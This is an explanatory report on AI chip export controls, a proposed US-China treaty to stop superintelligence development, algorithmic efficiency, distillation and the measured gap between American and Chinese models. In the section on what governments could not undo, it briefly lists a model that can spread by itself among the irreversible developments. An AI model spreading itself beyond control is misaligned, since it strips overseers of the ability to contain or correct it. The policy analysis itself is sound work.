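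Companies in the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea supply much of the chip industry's equipment and memory, yet none of the three countries would have a seat on the first council. Washington and Beijing could therefore jointly decide whether ASML might sell a machine to Samsung. Scher and colleagues expect that the council might later admit states with this kind of leverage, which would give more countries a veto.

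### Leaving the treaty

A member could leave with 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over its AI clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues found little precedent for such a demanding rule. A small country might comply under the threat of sanctions, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China dismantling its chip industry in order to leave.

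As a last resort, the draft would let members sabotage or attack a facility if there was credible evidence that its owner was trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also mention less violent safeguards. The two powers could install switches in each other's clusters, new chips could need regular approval from several countries, or members could keep their main data centres in third countries. Each safeguard would require a government to let foreigners disable or seize an important part of its economy.

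A production limit alone would not stop a country from using its existing chips to start a banned training run within days of the inspectors' departure. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world decommissioned its chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips in use because of their benefits, even though this shortens the warning time.

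### Where governments stand

Scher and colleagues judged that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence in 2025 to agree to a halt. They hope to build on a 2024 agreement between the two countries that restricts AI's control over nuclear weapons. Presidents Trump and Xi dealt with chip rules in October 2025 as part of a trade truce over export restrictions and minerals.

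Both governments would have to abandon aims they now pursue. The ban on research into chip manufacturing would keep SMIC behind TSMC for as long as the treaty lasted, and an American veto could keep EUV machines out of China. The United States would have to accept Chinese inspectors and, as Scher and colleagues concede, give up its lead in AI. Baker and colleagues describe how fear of falling behind has already led politicians in both countries to retreat from stricter domestic rules.

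UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for international oversight of AI, which is a broader aim than a limit on chip production. Governments could set up such oversight without letting inspectors into a fab.

Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China begin with smaller steps. They could open hotlines between officials, then exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres. They could also notify each other of very large training runs. The two countries would then negotiate limits while testing ways to check how chips are used. China might be reluctant to share even its data-centre locations while the United States uses what it learns about Chinese computing to tighten export controls.

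A crisis could speed this up. Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 each led to rapid international cooperation, even between enemies in the first case. They want governments and companies to start trial programmes now, because much of the equipment would take years to develop and governments responding to a crisis would have to use whatever already worked.

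## Does limiting chips limit AI, and what have the controls achieved?

A shortage of chips holds an AI developer back, but probably by months rather than years. The top American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as their Chinese rivals, according to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, yet the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only about seven months. Better algorithms shorten the delay for any developer short of chips. Chinese developers have shortened it further by renting or smuggling American chips and by training their models on answers from American models.

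### Better algorithms and data

Each year, developers need less computing to reach a given level of capability. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates of this yearly reduction that run from threefold to sixtyfold. For a run of fixed length on the same kind of chip,

chips needed later = chips needed today ÷ (yearly reduction)^years

At the low rate, which Scher and colleagues also used for their draft treaty, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 after three years. At the high rate, it would need about 1,700 after one year.

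The sixtyfold figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there objects that the result depends on a few models, such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for poor methods with enormous amounts of computing. Almost any later model looks efficient compared with these models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of twofold to fiftyfold.

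Even a tenfold yearly gain is hard to explain by the visible changes developers have made. It implies a millionfold gain in efficiency over the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which have fairly similar designs. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain came from better training data, including text written by other models. Some methods also save more computing in larger runs. In one experiment, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less computing than an older design in a run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. These runs were tiny by current standards, so the result may not hold for frontier models. If it does, a developer with few chips benefits less from better software. That developer would also find fewer improvements of its own, because AI companies spend most of their computing on experiments.

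Supporters of chip controls also reply that whoever has more chips gains from the same advances. Researchers multiply computing power by software efficiency to get "effective compute". Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that if a new method triples efficiency for two rivals, one with ten times the other's chips still has ten times the effective compute. A shortage does push engineers to use chips more efficiently, and DeepSeek has made some notable efficiency gains. But American companies can copy what Chinese developers publish, run more experiments and pay higher salaries, so Epoch AI sees little reason to expect the side with fewer chips to innovate faster.

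The reply is right about the ratio, but a constant ratio can mean a shrinking delay. If both sides' effective compute grows at the same yearly rate,

lead in years = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

A leader with 16 times its rival's computing power is about 21 months ahead if effective compute grows fivefold a year, but only about eight months ahead if it grows sixtyfold. That lead may be enough for a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. It doesn't help a government that wants to keep a particular dangerous capability out of everyone's reach, because the number of chips needed for that capability falls every year.

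### Spread-out training and longer reasoning

Training a model usually requires the chips to be at one site, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for longer and exchange less data. If these methods become good enough, a developer could train a dangerous model on many small clusters, each below the size that inspectors look for. CSIS reports that Chinese developers may already be training models across several data centres.

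Governments could respond by requiring smaller clusters to be registered, or by limiting the memory of unregistered clusters. Barnett also suggests asking internet providers to look for the traffic such a run would produce, though a competent developer might disguise it.

Rules on rented computing have the same weakness. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reports the views of a working group on chip controls. Several members thought that if a customer could split a job across ten clusters, the threshold for scrutiny might have to be ten times lower. Cloud companies would then have to compare activity across accounts, and would collect more data about legitimate users such as academics and start-ups. Other members replied that ordinary customers use so little computing that even a lower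 threshold would not affect most of them.

Reasoning models weaken training limits in another way, because they give better answers when they run for longer. A model trained within the limits might therefore become dangerous if its owner ran it for long enough. But longer runs also require chips. If they require a great many, only large clusters could do them, and inspectors would already be watching those clusters.

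Developers have also changed how they use computing. After pretraining a model on a huge body of text, they post-train it to do particular tasks well, increasingly by trial and error. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training rose from about 5 per cent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 55 per cent by late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67 to 7 per cent. Trial and error consists largely of running the model many times and scoring the results, so inspectors may find it harder to distinguish training from ordinary use.

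### Learning from American models

A developer can save much of this work by distillation, which CNAS (2026) defines as prompting one model and using its responses to train another. Companies often do this legitimately, for example to make a cheaper version of their own model. The dispute is over Chinese developers distilling American models without permission. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

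Distillation can work very well on a narrow task. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. General ability is harder to transfer, especially to a much smaller model. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a test of difficult science questions, while a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from it scored 49.1 per cent and a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.8. Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a developer get several times as much out of the same computing power, which would narrow a tenfold gap in computing power but not close it.

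The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that 16 times the computing power should put American companies about 13 months ahead, according to ChinaTalk, and that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months for China. Because the lead depends on the logarithm of the ratio of computing power, halving the lead is equivalent to giving Chinese developers four times as many chips. The remaining 6.5 months are close to the gap that others have measured, which lends the estimate some support. However, evidence on distillation is scarce, and IFP relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its own models.

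Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks the effect of distillation has been oversold. Beren argues that it gives a model a useful start in reasoning but is far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds that the campaigns Anthropic described had a very mixed impact, and notes that much distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data.

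Even a developer that distils well has trouble getting ahead of the models it copies. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that Zhang said copying Claude could keep closing the gap but would hardly let ByteDance surpass it. Another report attributed the ban to fear of provoking the White House.

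American companies are now trying to stop the practice by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90 to 99 per cent less data, but it expects them to find ways around the new defences. A customer who uses Claude to write software can still see the code it produces and the actions it takes, and a rival can train on those without seeing the reasoning.

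### What governments could not undo

Limits on chips have the least effect once a capable model can be downloaded. Since January 2026, the best downloadable models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

Barnett explains how governments could lose the option to restrain AI even if they later agreed that they needed to. Because a finished model can run on so few chips, the aim would be to prevent anyone from training a "catastrophically dangerous" model, a category that includes models able to speed up AI research enough to produce one. After that, even an honest developer could not prove that it had deleted every copy. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make restraint harder and judges how easily governments could reverse each one:

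| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Possible | Ways to defeat chip monitoring; political influence of AI companies; states refusing inspection; weak enforcement |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; chip production in too many places; distributed training; failed limits on research; economic dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less computing; the training or release of a dangerous model; the release of a model that can spread by itself |

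All the developments in the last row concern software. A government can search for chips it has lost track of, and those chips eventually wear out, but it cannot make researchers forget an algorithm. Tracking chips therefore gains time, and how much depends on how fast the software improves.

Barnett wants governments to begin now, since nobody knows where the point of no return is. They would locate existing stocks of chips and restrict chipmaking tools to countries likely to accept inspections later. They would also encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. Many Chinese developers got around the export rules by renting, but a cloud company can cut off a customer more easily than a seller can recover a chip.

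Barnett expects these steps to cost relatively little today, which may be too optimistic given what the latest controls have already cost. The argument for acting early is also no help in deciding how far to go. If the point of no return could be anywhere, the same reasoning would support much stricter measures, and would have supported them five years ago.

### How far behind Chinese models are

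Several organisations have measured the gap between American and Chinese models. Epoch AI compares them on an index that combines many benchmarks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tests individual Chinese models. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, quotes results on hacking tasks from Britain's AI Security Institute. Two other comparisons measure the gap in scores instead of time. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports one by Bloomberg Intelligence, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports one by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

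| Source of figures | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months behind on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months behind |
| Clark | Leading open models on hacking tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| The Business Times | LiveBench scores, October 2026 | 3 per cent lower, compared with 15 per cent earlier in the year |
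| Tom's Hardware | Artificial Analysis scores, November 2026 | 47 points, compared with 65 for the best American model |

The last two rows come from different tests of different models, which helps explain why they seem to contradict each other (47 is 28 per cent lower than 65). DeepSeek's September model scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, but only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. Artificial Analysis had just changed its tests in ways that lowered Chinese scores a little, and American companies had released stronger models in the meantime. The gap in points also depends on how hard the questions are, because strong models get similar scores on an easy test.

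Estimates of the American lead in months are easier to compare, and most fall between four and eight. They may be too low. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but ChinaTalk adds about two months because OpenAI and Anthropic often hold back their best models for a while, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Tang Jie of Zhipu, a leading Chinese AI developer, has said the gap may be widening, and Tom's Hardware suggests it could reach nine months.

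None of these measurements shows how large the gap would have been without the controls. Epoch AI's data starts in 2023, after the first controls took effect, so it includes no earlier period for comparison.

### Signs of a chip shortage

Accounts from inside Chinese companies suggest that a shortage of chips is holding them back, though the most specific accounts come from unnamed people. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had expected to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One source said the new American limits on rented computing could delay it to the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot, another leading developer, said the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its computing abroad. A former ByteDance researcher,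 quoted by AI Under Heaven, named the chip shortage as one reason some Chinese developers distilled Claude instead of building what they needed themselves.

Anthropic also says that Chinese developers have excellent researchers and are held back by a lack of computing power. It has a commercial interest in saying so, but Qian, who thinks Americans worry too much about China, reaches much the same conclusion by eliminating other explanations until only advanced chips and memory remain. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and spare power is no use without chips. Chinese and American developers pretrain on largely the same public internet, about 1.1 per cent of which is in Chinese. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025.

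CSIS argues against measuring national totals, because China could match the best American models with fewer chips than the United States has if it gathered enough of them in one place for one developer. In 2025 CSIS judged that China could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, as many as the biggest American training runs used at the time, and could perhaps expand it to several hundred thousand. Beijing is also linking data centres into a national computing network, so that it can direct their capacity where it wants.

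The American frontier has moved a long way since then. Colossus 2 alone has more computing power than Epoch AI's census attributed to all Chinese owners at the end of 2025, though smuggled and rented chips would add to the Chinese figure. To pool China's chips, the government would still have to take them from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which need them to serve customers. Much of what it collected would be older or slower hardware that is hard to combine. CSIS itself expects patchwork clusters to become inadequate once a single model needs millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. Until then, a state willing to put one military or research project ahead of its AI industry could probably still find enough chips.

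Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. Moonshot and Alibaba depend more than other developers on Nvidia chips abroad. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, although DeepSeek's earlier attempt to train on Huawei's chips failed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects developers who have already adapted to Chinese hardware to have a head start.

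### Several causes at once

American companies would have more chips than Chinese ones even without the controls, because they have more money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. IFP's 13 months is an estimate of the effect of the whole difference in computing power, whatever caused it, so the effect of the controls could be a good deal smaller.

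China has never been fully cut off from American chips, so no one has seen what effect that would have. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that thinks the controls work where officials enforce them, expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of China's AI computing at the end of 2027. In 2026, Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI, mostly gaming and design models that fall just under the limits. Chinese companies also rented servers abroad. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet to the 300 servers they had rented could have taken months.

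If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of several changes made within a year was responsible. In January 2026 the United States allowed sales of the H200, but the Chinese government told its companies to hold off, so the shortage that followed was partly China's choice. Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their defences against distillation in the autumn. In November the United States restricted rented computing, and Tao reports that Nvidia also stopped shipping H200-generation chips to China.

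Chan suggests telling some of the causes apart by looking at which releases slow down. Losing access to American models' outputs should mainly hurt post-training and slow the updates between major releases, while losing rented chips should mainly hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagships. If updates keep coming but flagships are delayed, the chip rules are the more likely cause. The delay to GLM-5.5 is so far weak evidence that the chip rules are holding back flagships. A model due in November had probably finished most of its training before the rental rule took effect on the 19th, and data centres with existing Chinese customers have until February to get a licence. The rule may prolong the delay, but it is less likely to have started it.

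The evidence on enforcement is a little better. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits for chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent. Smugglers may have moved some of that trade to other countries. Tang and Tran warn that closing one route can also increase demand for another, since a company that can no longer rent chips has more reason to smuggle them.

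### Have the controls made China more self-sufficient?

Critics say that American controls have helped the companies they were meant to hold back. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued in 2025 that strict rules on sales to the rest of the world would drive buyers to Huawei. Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up* reports that Sacks still wanted to keep the leading American chips out of China. Nvidia argues for selling in China too, out of the same fear that buyers will turn to Huawei.

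China wanted to make its own chips before the controls began. Beijing set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first broad controls on AI chips, and in 2015 it gave semiconductors a prominent place in its Made in China 2025 plan. Earlier American measures, including restrictions on Huawei and the blocking of EUV sales from 2019, may have strengthened this existing ambition.

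Beijing also kept promoting Chinese chips when Washington relaxed the rules. Tang and Tran cite estimates that the H200 policy would have let Chinese companies buy almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that China's fabs were expected to make in 2026. Chinese regulators nevertheless reportedly approved some imports only if the buyer also bought Chinese chips, under a "70:30" ratio, and cautioned companies against buying foreign chips they did not strictly need. Tang and Tran conclude that Beijing would use the H200 as a stopgap until its own industry could supply more chips. If so, selling American chips to China does not keep it dependent on them for long.

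This is good evidence of what Beijing wants, but weaker evidence of how fast Chinese companies can achieve it. Many of them prefer Nvidia's chips, which come with better software, and would buy fewer from Huawei if they had the choice. Controls take that choice away and give Chinese suppliers customers, revenue and practice. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst quoted by Tao, expects that a long halt in H200 shipments would speed up the move to Chinese chips. The memory shortage has already had a similar effect at CXMT. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that Chinese hardware was closing the gap on several measures almost three years after the controls began, though major bottlenecks remained.

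A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, but controls on chipmaking tools, such as a ban on EUV machines, limit how many good chips Huawei can make for them. The critics therefore have a stronger case against chip controls than against tool controls. A government that worried mainly about Chinese self-sufficiency could sell China somewhat older chips and refuse it the machines, though this would strengthen China's AI industry in the meantime. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that recent rule changes could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold.

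Beijing can reduce Chinese purchases from Nvidia at any time, so American sellers were never assured of keeping the Chinese market. But Chinese chipmakers do gain money and experience from a protected market, and these gains will matter most in the 2030s if China can replace foreign chipmaking tools by then.

### What the controls cost

Nvidia loses sales, though fewer than the size of the Chinese market suggests. A million H200s would bring in about $25 billion at the average price Huang has given for chips of that generation, but Nvidia would not have sold them all because Beijing discourages purchases. Nvidia can also sell much of what it makes to others. Amazon, for example, does not expect to be able to meet its customers' demand for computing power in 2026 or 2027. But American data centres are already retiring H200s, so Nvidia could not simply redirect finished H200s and would have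 to use its manufacturing capacity for newer chips.

Data-centre companies in Southeast Asia have fewer ways to recover. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of its work, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four countries in the region, and banks paused related loans. Some of the business is only delayed, and some data centres may find other tenants. For now, the region has idle computing capacity while companies elsewhere cannot get enough, according to Tom's Hardware.

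The diplomatic damage is harder to quantify. Countries that built data centres around American chips have learned that Washington can change the terms afterwards. Israeli chip designers and South Korean packaging firms face new checks under the same rule, and the Dutch and Japanese governments face pressure to restrict their own toolmakers further. The strongest controls depend on Dutch and Japanese cooperation, so a dispute with them could do the United States more harm than Nvidia's lost sales in China.
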